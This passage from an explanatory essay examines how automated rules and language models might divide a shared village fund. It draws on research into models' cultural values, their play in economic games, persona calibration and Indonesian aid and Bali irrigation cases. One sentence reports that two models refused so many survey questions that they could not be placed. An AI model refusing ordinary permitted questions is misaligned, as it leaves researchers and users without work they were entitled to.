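However, a rule's effect on later behaviour is hard to predict. In *From good institutions to good norms*, central punishment made people more generous afterwards but had no clear direct effect on their willingness to punish others. Wardil, Silva and da Silva (2019), in *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, warn that good experiences in settings where cooperation pays well can make people less cooperative elsewhere. *Reverberation effect of communication in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which cooperation declined after the researchers removed high financial incentives, possibly below that of people who had never had them.

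Better algorithms solve only part of this problem. Tacchetti and colleagues recommend letting simulated players adapt fully to each version of a rule before the program changes it, so that the rule and the players' behaviour don't both change at once. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes a planner that infers people's hidden traits and accounts for how they adapt to its incentives. But the planner is designed to maximize the sum of everyone's returns, so it learns to steer people towards higher earnings whether or not they approve.

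The programmers of the village fund could learn more by suspending the penalty for a season. If contributions fell back to 30 percent, the villagers had probably been giving more only to avoid the penalty. If contributions stayed at 50 percent, the villagers might have come to agree with the program, or they might always have thought half was right but given less because they expected their neighbours to. To tell which, the programmers would need to have asked the villagers what they thought was right before switching the program on.

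## Whose standard language models apply

Programs that learn a standard from people's play or votes need thousands of games before they can divide any money. The village could skip those games by asking a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns from huge amounts of text and responds to written requests. Someone would type "Divide 1,200 coins fairly among these four households". Nobody would have told the model what the villagers consider fair, so it would apply whatever standard it had learned in training.

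### Placing models on a map of values

Researchers often look for a model's default values by asking it questions from the World Values Survey. Social scientists summarise that survey in the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country by its respondents' answers on ten indicators. The indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), include happiness, trust, national pride, the importance of God and views on abortion. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (a concern with security) to "self-expression" (a concern with personal freedom).

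In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused so many questions that they could not be placed. The other ten, four of them Chinese, fell in the self-expression half of the map.

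Their exact positions were much less certain. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by up to 2.4 units, about as far apart as some real countries are. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much the answer varies when the researcher repeats the same request, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much it varies when she rewords the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the models' average answers differ. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent.

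This is a good reason not to rank models as more or less Western. It is weaker evidence against the finding that they lean the same way, because $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ compares models with each other, not with countries. If all twelve gave the same Western answer, the ratio would be very large even though the lean was obvious. Most of the twelve are also small or fairly old, but a newer model leans the same way. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries.

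None of the ten indicators is about dividing money, though, so a model's place on the map is weak evidence about what it would do with the fund.

### How models play economic games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved fairly similarly in games of coordination and competition. In games of cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

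A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, much like people in industrialised countries, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. A village that chose a model for its price would also be adopting that model's standard of fairness.

Some of these gaps may come from the study's design. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected, so its average depends heavily on how its opponents played. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models, which cooperated about 39 percent of the time, may have faced opponents that defected more often. Such opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low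 rate, because it cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

Average cooperation rates also hide what models do in the last round. When the models knew that a game would last ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, so anyone looking only at the first nine rounds would have missed the change.

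The results also don't carry over from one version to the next. Cooperation rose from 8.3 percent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso reports that cooperation collapsed at OpenAI, from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but this partly compares models of different sizes, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Developers have since released newer models, and these figures are a poor basis for predicting how those would play.

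### The same game in English and Vietnamese

A villager would probably write to the model in her own language, and the language can change how a model plays. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play a public goods game for ten rounds, with instructions in either English or Vietnamese. In each round, a copy either contributes 10 units or keeps them, and the common fund is multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, depending on the version of the game. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, which are now old models.

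Cooperation rose with the factor in both languages. It usually started at 40 to 60 percent, then fell faster and further in Vietnamese. When the models were also instructed to be cooperative, cooperation was up to 29 percentage points higher in English. GPT-4o had the largest gap and Mistral Large had almost none. Models instructed to be selfish hardly contributed in either language. The averages come from only six to ten runs per model, so the size of each gap is uncertain.

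Huynh and colleagues suggest that the language brings cultural associations with it, but their own paper shows how easily such an explanation can fit any result. They also sorted play in a prisoner's dilemma into strategies. The main text reports that Arabic produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese. The appendix reports that English produced the most defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation, and it attributes the Vietnamese result to collectivist norms. The two accounts can't both be right, and Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human players to check either against.

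### Five languages and ten sizes of payoff

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). They had pairs of copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In each language, each model played ten times at each of ten payoff sizes with each of four personality combinations. The published analysis covers five models, which account for 10,000 of the 12,000 pairings in the full data set.

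The payoffs are penalties, as in a police interrogation, and the instructions tell each player to keep its own total low:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You lose 6 | You lose 0 |
| You choose B | You lose 10 | You lose 2 |

Each player does better by choosing A, whatever the other does, but both do better if both choose B than if both choose A, so B counts as cooperation. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a number between 0.01 and 1,000. This is like changing the currency, and according to standard theory it shouldn't affect anyone's choice.

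It did affect the models. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of cooperation across the ten sizes. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when its instructions included "You are cooperative" than when they included "You are selfish".

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", tiny penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
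|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

When penalties were tiny, with no number in the game above 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues did not find the cause, but misreading the penalties as rewards would produce the same pattern. B would then be the greedy choice, because it gives 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. A model playing selfishly would look cooperative, and one playing generously would look selfish. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku made this mistake in Vietnamese, also with tiny penalties.

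Within each model, the effect of penalty size varied by a factor of about two across languages. Four of the five models were most sensitive to it in English. But the language in which a model cooperated most differed from model to model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each language carries its speakers' norms. The instructions also differed across languages. The Arabic and Chinese versions described the outcomes as penalties and then told the player to maximise its reward, which makes the misreading easy. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts, and say that their results do not identify a cultural mechanism.

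### A language is not a community

To show that a model prompted in Vietnamese plays like Vietnamese people, a researcher would need to compare it with Vietnamese people playing the same game. If a language is shared by many communities, even a close match would leave open which speakers the model resembles. People speak English in both Boston and Nairobi, and a model that gives one answer in English can't match both groups if they answer differently.

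Using the local language has done little to bring models closer to its speakers, and has sometimes made the match worse, in studies that compare the two. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with those of real people in four cities. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, both models were further from the real choices when they worked in Chinese than in English.

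Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a broader test with 101 questions from the World Values Survey and thirteen combinations of country and language. They measured the gap between a model's answer to the plain English question and the answers that people in each place had given. Then they tried four ways of closing it. They translated the question, told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Dividing each average improvement by the original gap gives the share closed:

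| Model | Translation only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3 235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Translation alone moved three of the four models further from the people who speak the language.

### Naming the country

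Naming the country works better, though not everywhere. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, it improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries in later models such as GPT-4o. Wedgwood and colleagues found the clearest gains on religion, gender roles and work, and little progress on trust in institutions and on democracy. Models may have learned little beyond the well-known differences between countries. What they have learned may also be outdated, since *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models represent cultural change within countries unreliably.

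These prompts can't reproduce disagreement within a country, because the model gives a single answer to each question. If 62 percent of people choose one option, a model that picks it still doesn't match the other 38 percent. Because this method can't close the whole gap in the table, closing a fifth of it is a better result than it sounds.

Asking for a prediction also lets people check the answer, an advantage the scores don't capture. If the model predicts that villagers would divide the fund by need, the programmers can ask the villagers whether they would. With partial pooling, the programmers could even use the prediction as a starting estimate, which the villagers' answers would outweigh as more of them came in.

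### Personas built from survey answers

Abels and colleagues try to recover the range of views in a country, as well as the average. Their method builds a simulated population out of real survey respondents:

1. They pick a respondent from the country at random and turn her answers on the cultural map's questions into short descriptions of her values. These descriptions are her persona.
2. They give the model the persona and a new survey question, and record the probability that it assigns to each possible answer.
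3. They repeat this for many respondents and average the probabilities.
4. They spread the probabilities out, because the model's answers are much more alike than people's.

The fourth step is the calibration. The usual way to spread probabilities out is to raise the "temperature" $T$, which flattens them but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction that holds the average still:

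$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$, $r_k$ is that answer's number on the scale, and $q_k$ is the new probability. A computer finds the value of $\beta$ that restores the original average. Suppose a model answers a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and $T$ is 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 |
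| After flattening | 6% | 6% | 13% | 61% | 13% | 3.68 |
| After the correction | 2% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% | 3.95 |

The correction raises the standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.81 but leaves the average unchanged, so it can't fix an average that was wrong to begin with. Whether the average is right depends on the personas.

Abels and colleagues tested the method in ten countries and territories, nine of them at the edges of the cultural map, on survey questions they had not used for the personas. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answer better than country prompts or descriptions of age, sex and education did. The gains were largest in places that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Calibration then brought the spread of answers much closer to that of real respondents. To test this fairly, they chose the temperature for each question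 using only the other questions.

Some of the test was easy because the persona details and the test questions come from the same survey. For example, a persona that mentions how important God is to someone makes it much easier to guess how important religion is to her. Spread is scored by variance, which would not distinguish a village split into two camps from one with a wide scatter of opinions. The method also predicts a population's answers, not any particular person's.

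The larger difficulty for the village fund is that the personas need survey answers from the villagers. Programmers who can survey villagers about God, abortion and national pride can also ask them directly how to divide the money. Abels and colleagues themselves warn against replacing public consultation with simulated answers.

### Training a model on norms

Another approach is to change the model itself. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree and turned each country's most common answer into a statement of its norm. They then trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. A second model scored each reply +1 if it supported the country's norms, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 if it was evasive or off topic.

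The study compared the model's answers with each country's actual distribution of answers, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Across nine countries, the average score rose from 72 to 83, while ordinary training on examples reached 79. The score combines the average and spread of the answers, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The reward doesn't account for spread, so if 55 percent of a country agrees with a statement, a reply that expresses the view of the other 45 percent loses a point.

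One model trained on all nine countries did better than models trained on a single country in eight of nine cases. That is odd if the training works by teaching each country's norms. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer survey questions at all, since evasive replies received no credit.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained seven small models on invented conversations. A larger model played both people in everyday scenes, such as a meeting in a Suzhou teahouse, and labelled what each speaker intended. On 44 survey questions in five countries, the gap between the distribution of a model's answers and that of real respondents' answers fell by at most 15 percent, for a Llama model. It fell by less than 1 percent for a Mistral model and rose slightly for the largest Qwen model. The conversations may reproduce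 stereotypes of China from the larger model. One of its labels explains a speaker's modesty as what Chinese culture expects towards someone older or of higher status.

### Preferences from several countries

Developers commonly finish a model's training with human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The result depends on who compares the replies. Recruiting people from many countries may correct a biased average, but the model may still not reflect how much their preferences vary. If six raters in ten prefer an equal split, a model trained on their preferences will tend to recommend an equal split every time, wherever the raters come from.

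Liu, Gu and colleagues audited more than twenty Chinese and Western models and found that neither group worked reliably across cultures. They concluded that retraining on diverse data preserved cultural variation better than human feedback did. One method they describe trains a model to match its probabilities for each answer to the percentages in a country's survey. This directly targets the spread of answers within a country, at least for questions that have already been surveyed there.

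Public input has the same weakness as paid raters' judgments if it comes from too few places. DeepMind's vote-winning controller learned from players' votes, but all the players lived in Britain or the United States. Adding countries would force the designers to decide how much weight to give each one.

### What people expect of a model that acts for them

People may not want a language model to apply a standard, even if it has the right one. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people to identify the most common opinion in their group. In Britain, 1,153 people rated ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game, where either a person or a language model acting for that person chose the split. In the United States, 1,505 people rated refusing offers in an ultimatum game, where the model either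 made the offer or decided whether to accept it.

Ratings run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The table shows how much they changed when a model took over one of the roles:

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model makes the split | Person refuses a model's offer | Model refuses a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
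| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated nearly every split that gave the recipient £7 or less, including the equal split, as clearly worse when a model made it. A fund could therefore pay out exactly what the villagers think is right and still lose some of their approval because a model made the decision.

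People did not object to a model refusing an unfair offer on someone's behalf. None of the differences in the last column is statistically reliable. People also found it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer was generous. This may be because turning down a generous person seems rude, while a model has no feelings to hurt.

These ratings come from bystanders in two WEIRD countries, and a delegated gift could mean something different where gifts create debts. If a model made a large offer to an Au villager on a neighbour's behalf, the villager would need to know whether accepting it would put him in debt to the neighbour.

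## When a central rule replaced a local one: two cases from Indonesia

Online games and survey ratings give only indirect evidence of what happens when a government applies an outside standard to real villages. Two well-studied cases from Indonesia give more direct evidence. In one, a statistical formula determined which households received cash. In the other, a national farming policy set the planting schedule for rice terraces in Bali. Neither rule was an AI system. The formula was a weighted sum that a clerk could have calculated by hand, and the schedule was an order from officials.

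### Three ways to choose who gets aid

Many poor Indonesians work informally and have no record of their earnings, so the government can't simply check their incomes. During economic crises from 2005 on, it paid ten dollars a month to about 19 million households, chosen using lists from neighbourhood leaders and a formula. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money went to households that weren't poor and that 47 percent of poor households got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because people were so angry about the lists.

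For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to test three methods in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces, assigning each neighbourhood to a method at random. Neighbourhoods had 54 households on average, and about 30 percent of households received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about three dollars, or slightly more than a day's wage).

In 209 neighbourhoods, a formula predicted each household's consumption, meaning the value of what its members use in a month, per person:

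1. Statisticians took earlier surveys that recorded both consumption and 49 easily observed facts, such as wall type, motorbikes, schooling and family size. They estimated how strongly each fact predicted consumption.
2. They did this separately for each district, because the signs of poverty vary from place to place.
3. Government staff visited every household and recorded the 49 facts.
4. A computer calculated the predictions, and the households with the lowest ones received the money.

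Suppose a simplified formula starts at 200,000 rupiah per person, adds 90,000 for brick walls and 110,000 for a motorbike, and subtracts 20,000 for each child. A family with brick walls, a motorbike and two children scores 360,000, which is above the poverty line of about 320,000. If the father fell ill last month and the family now lives on 250,000 per person, its score is still 360,000. The real formulas accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

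In another 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked each other's households. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best-off. He drew cards with household names in random order, asked which of the first two households was better off, and then asked where each new card belonged on the string. The meetings averaged about 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the lowest-ranked households received the money.

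The remaining 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid. Residents ranked every household, and the government then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked ones, checking one and a half times as many as it could pay. With 16 payments available, for example, it would check 24 households and pay the 16 with the lowest scores. The check was meant to stop local leaders from steering money to their friends.

### The winner depends on the definition

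Before the trial, independent surveyors measured consumption in a sample of 5,756 households. A method made an error if it paid a household whose measured consumption was above the poverty line or left out one below it. The formula got 30 percent of households wrong, and each of the other methods got about 33 percent wrong. This difference is only marginally significant.

Most of the extra errors involved households near the poverty line. Among the less well-off half of the households above the line, 23 percent received money under the formula and about 30 percent under the residents' ranking. Among the poorer half of the households below it, both methods left out nearly half. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme that paid 100,000 rupiah a month. It would reduce the poverty rate from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and to 32.0 percent with either alternative,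 but the half-point difference between the methods could be due to chance.

The surveyors had also asked people to rank their neighbours in confidence and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched four different standards, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Standard | Formula | Residents | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
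| Neighbours' confidential rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula does better by the government's definition of poverty, but the residents' ranking does better by the other three. We would expect residents' public ranking to resemble their private ones, so the last row, where each household judged only itself, is stronger evidence.

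Residents also complained less about their own method. Suggestion boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood after the formula, 1.1 after the hybrid and 0.6 after the residents' ranking. Among neighbourhood heads, 57 percent considered the formula appropriate, compared with 76 percent for the hybrid and 94 percent for the residents' ranking. If the goal had been approval, as it was for DeepMind's vote-winning rule, the residents' ranking would have won easily. The hybrid made about as many errors as the residents' ranking, was less popular and cost the most to run.

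People may have liked the process more than the list it produced. They were equally satisfied whether the whole neighbourhood was invited to the meeting or only a few leaders, and their satisfaction didn't depend on how closely the list resembled the formula's. Knowing that local people had decided may have been enough. But residents also wanted fewer names added or removed, so they probably agreed more with the choices too.

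### What residents meant by poverty

Residents may have ranked households differently because they lacked information, got tired or had another idea of poverty. Lack of information is probably not the main reason, because their private rankings correlated with measured consumption even after Alatas and colleagues accounted for all the facts in the formula. Residents therefore knew something about consumption that the formula didn't include.

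Tiredness may have mattered more. Residents considered the households in random order, and errors were five to ten percentage points less common for the first household than for those in the second half of the meeting. At the start, residents made slightly fewer errors than the formula, even by the consumption standard. The estimates are uncertain, but shorter meetings might close some of the gap.

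There is also good evidence that residents had a different idea of poverty. Among households with the same consumption per person, residents at the meetings ranked widows about 11 percentile points poorer and relatives of local leaders about 5 points richer, perhaps because leaders' families can get help in a crisis. Families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol ranked slightly poorer, so residents apparently did not try to punish them. Alatas and colleagues think residents were judging how well a household could earn and cope with bad luck. Some residents may instead have treated widowhood as a sign of low consumption and given it too much weight.

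Residents also considered a large household better off than a small one with the same consumption per person, since people who live together share a roof and a kitchen. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that they treated a household of four as needing about a third more than a person living alone, if the two were otherwise similar. Dividing consumption by the number of people implies that the larger household needs four times as much. The programmers of the village fund had to choose between counting households and counting people, and these residents' judgments were much closer to counting households.

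The government had already adjusted its formula to local conditions by estimating separate weights for each district, but the definition of poverty was the same everywhere.

### Checking for favouritism

Local leaders might use a ranking meeting to help their relatives, which economists call elite capture. To test for this, Alatas and colleagues limited attendance in a random half of the neighbourhoods with meetings to seven people whom the neighbourhood head picked. The error rate was almost the same as in the open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money when residents did the ranking than under the formula.

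This is reassuring, but a single payment of three dollars gives people little reason to cheat. Monthly payments for several years might lead to more cheating, and Alatas and colleagues say people could learn to manipulate the meetings over time. People have learned to manipulate some formulas too.

A later trial in 600 villages added self-targeting, in which people who consider themselves poor apply for aid. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Targeting the poor* that self-targeting reached poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to administer. Community ranking was again worse than the formula at identifying the poor.

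A machine-learning model could replace the formula, adding data such as phone records or satellite images to the facts about roofs and motorbikes, and it might well predict consumption more accurately. But even a model that predicted consumption perfectly would rank a widow and a married man with equal consumption as equally poor, while these residents would rank them differently.

### Water, pests and planting dates in Bali

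Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces that they flood with river water, and those upstream can take water first. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a *subak*. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) reports that a subak has between 50 and 400 members and can fine those who steal water. Each subak has ties to water temples, and leaders of neighbouring subaks meet every year at a regional temple to agree on planting dates.

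The dates matter because rice needs the most water at the start of a planting cycle, and there may not be enough if everyone plants at once. But if farmers plant at different times, insects and rats can move between fields and always find food. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports that pests destroy about 1 percent of the crop when farmers harvest together and leave their fields empty at the same time. Under continuous cropping, losses can exceed 50 percent.

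Lansing and Miller describe the problem as a game between an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer, who each choose one of two planting dates. Suppose a perfect harvest is 100 sacks. If both farmers choose the same date, the downstream farmer loses 30 sacks to water shortage. If they choose different dates, each farmer loses 40 sacks to pests where pests are bad, or 25 where they are milder.

| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
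|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Different dates, severe pests | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Different dates, mild pests | 75 | 75 | 150 |

When pests are severe, both farmers want the same date and only need someone to name it. A temple can do this without the power to punish, because neither farmer gains by ignoring the agreed date.

With mild pests, the downstream farmer would rather plant at a different time and harvest 75 sacks than plant at the same time and harvest 70. The upstream farmer still wants the same date. In the model, they end up choosing dates at random, and their combined harvest averages 160 sacks. Worse pests would therefore raise the total to 170, by giving the downstream farmer a reason to cooperate. The upstream farmer could also share some water. If he lost 10 sacks by sharing and his neighbour's loss fell to 20, they would harvest 90 and 80, and both would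 get more than by planting at different times.

Let $\delta$ be the downstream farmer's loss from water shortage and $\rho$ each farmer's loss from pests. Both farmers prefer the same date when $\rho > \delta$. But the total harvest is larger with the same date whenever $2\rho > \delta$, because pests hurt both farmers and the shortage hurts only one.

Farmers' survey answers fit the model fairly well. The 90 farmers came from six subaks that form upstream and downstream pairs. Those upstream mostly named pests as the bigger problem, while those downstream mostly named water shortages.

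### New rice and a new schedule

In the 1970s, the Indonesian government promoted high-yielding rice, chemical fertiliser and pesticides as part of the Green Revolution. By 1977, farmers were growing the new rice on 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. The government required them to grow two or three crops a year. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* explains that they had to start each new crop immediately after harvesting the last, instead of following the pattern set at the temples.

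Harvests rose at first, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Within a few years, farming officials reported chaotic water schedules and a rapid increase in pests. When insects called brown planthoppers attacked the crop, farmers switched to a resistant variety, which then caught a virus. The next variety resisted the virus but was vulnerable to another disease. Lansing and Miller report that harvests fell sharply between 1982 and 1985 and that some areas lost nearly everything.

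The anthropologist Stephen Lansing was studying the temples at the time. According to the US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, he told development officials that the temple rituals were a successful system of ecological management, but the officials persisted with their plan. In 1987 he began working with the ecologist James Kremer on a computer simulation of 172 subaks along two rivers. As Lansing and Miller describe it, the simulation works as follows:

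1. Each subak starts with a random planting schedule.
2. The computer calculates rainfall, river flow, crop growth and the spread of pests, and works out every subak's harvest.
3. Each subak compares its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and copies the schedule of the most successful one if that neighbour did better.
4. The computer repeats this for the next year.

Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into large blocks that planted together, much as they did under the temples. When pests were milder, only small groups coordinated. The model's predictions for two harvests in 1989 correlated with the actual yields at about 0.90.

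The National Science Foundation credits the simulation with helping to change officials' minds, but it funded Lansing's research, so it is not a neutral source. Farmers were also pressing for a return to coordinated planting. The government now recognises the temples' role in pest control.

### Objections to the Bali story

Pest outbreaks outside Bali are the strongest evidence against blaming the new schedule alone. Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, describes planthopper outbreaks in Java and in other Asian countries that adopted the new rice. He attributes Indonesia's outbreaks to insecticides, which can kill the spiders and other predators that eat pests, and to reliance on a few closely related varieties. Bali's farmers changed their seeds, chemicals and schedules at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the damage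 each change caused.

*Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012) accuses Lansing of reading his sources selectively to fit his theory. It also reports an objection by the anthropologist Andrew Vayda that the two main insect pests were much less of a threat before the Green Revolution. If so, temple schedules may not have been what kept the pests under control. The figures of 1 percent and 50 percent are still good reason to think coordination helps, but they don't show what caused the collapse.

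Historians and anthropologists also disagree about who ran the system. Lansing describes it as the work of farmers, but Schulte Nordholt (2010), in *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, argues that large-scale irrigation before colonial rule depended largely on royal dynasties. If he is right, some of the rules that look local began as orders from Balinese royalty.

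The models have weaknesses too. *Coordination in Irrigation Systems*, a reanalysis of the Lansing–Kremer simulation, found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves depended on assumptions about pests and farmers' decision-making. Brooks and colleagues point out that such models start with subaks already in place, so they can't explain where subaks came from.

Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali’s ancient rice terraces*, compared a newer model with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. The sizes of the areas where farmers planted at the same time matched well, but only when the effects of pests and water shortage were set so that neither dominated. Simulated harvests also rose about as quickly when farmers copied the majority as when they copied their most successful neighbour, so good harvests are weak evidence of how real farmers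 decide.

### Failing by one's own measure

| | Aid formula | Rice policy in Bali |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted to measure or raise | Consumption per person | Rice production |
| What the rule left out | Any hardship beyond predicted consumption per person | The effect of one field's schedule on its neighbours |
| How the problem came to light | Complaint cards, interviews and rankings, within months | Failed harvests over several years, then research |

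In Bali, farmers and officials both wanted large harvests, and the policy failed to produce them, so anyone who counted the rice could eventually see that something was wrong. The aid formula, however, did well by its own measure, so a government that checked only consumption would have concluded that the formula was the best of the three methods. More consumption data would only have made the government more confident. The researchers discovered the disagreement by asking residents what they thought.

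An automated controller could repeat either mistake, but the risks are different. A controller that tracked harvests every season might have abandoned the officials' schedule in Bali sooner than they did. The Lansing–Kremer simulation found a workable schedule simply by having neighbours copy each other. But a controller scored on consumption would get no sign from its scores that residents defined poverty differently, however quickly it learned.

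These two cases are also too few and too different to show how often central rules do harm. The aid trial compared methods side by side, but its organisers introduced the ranking meetings themselves, so it did not test what happens when a government replaces an existing village custom. In Bali, the government did replace an existing custom, but there was no comparison group. The same national programme that disrupted planting in Bali also helped to raise Indonesia's average rice yield from 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s.

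## One standard, many standards or a shared minimum

In Indonesia, residents and the government had different ideas of poverty, and a controller that hands out aid has to follow one or the other.

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three views of such disagreements. Monists believe in one ultimate moral truth. Relativists deny that different societies can share a standard. Pluralists think several conflicting values can all be legitimate, although some may suit a given situation better than others. Holding one of these views does not settle which target to choose. For example, a monist might let every village choose its own target if she thinks self-government is part of the one true morality.

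### One standard for everyone

Suppose two villages draw on the same national fund. By custom, the first gives widows a full share and the second gives them nothing. A widow in the second village has the same needs as one in the first, but she goes hungry because of where she lives. Universalists, who favour a single standard, think a controller that followed both customs would wrong her. They argue that some practices, such as slavery, are unfair everywhere, and that equal treatment means deciding like cases by the same rule. A single published rule also lets people check whether officials have paid them correctly.

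Disagreement between societies doesn't refute this view. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and some of them were wrong.

A more serious objection is that one rule can treat people unequally when their circumstances differ. A fund that gives every household 300 coins pays a person living alone as much as a family of six. Universalists can reply by making the rule more general. "Meet everyone's basic needs" is one standard, but it leads to different payments in a fishing hamlet and a city. This answers the objection, but a more general rule needs more interpretation. Before a program could apply this one, someone would have to decide whether a daughter's wedding counts as a basic need.

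### A standard for each community

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that one society may consider antisocial what another considers a human right. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse quote this warning in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) as an example of the view that morality varies dramatically between societies.

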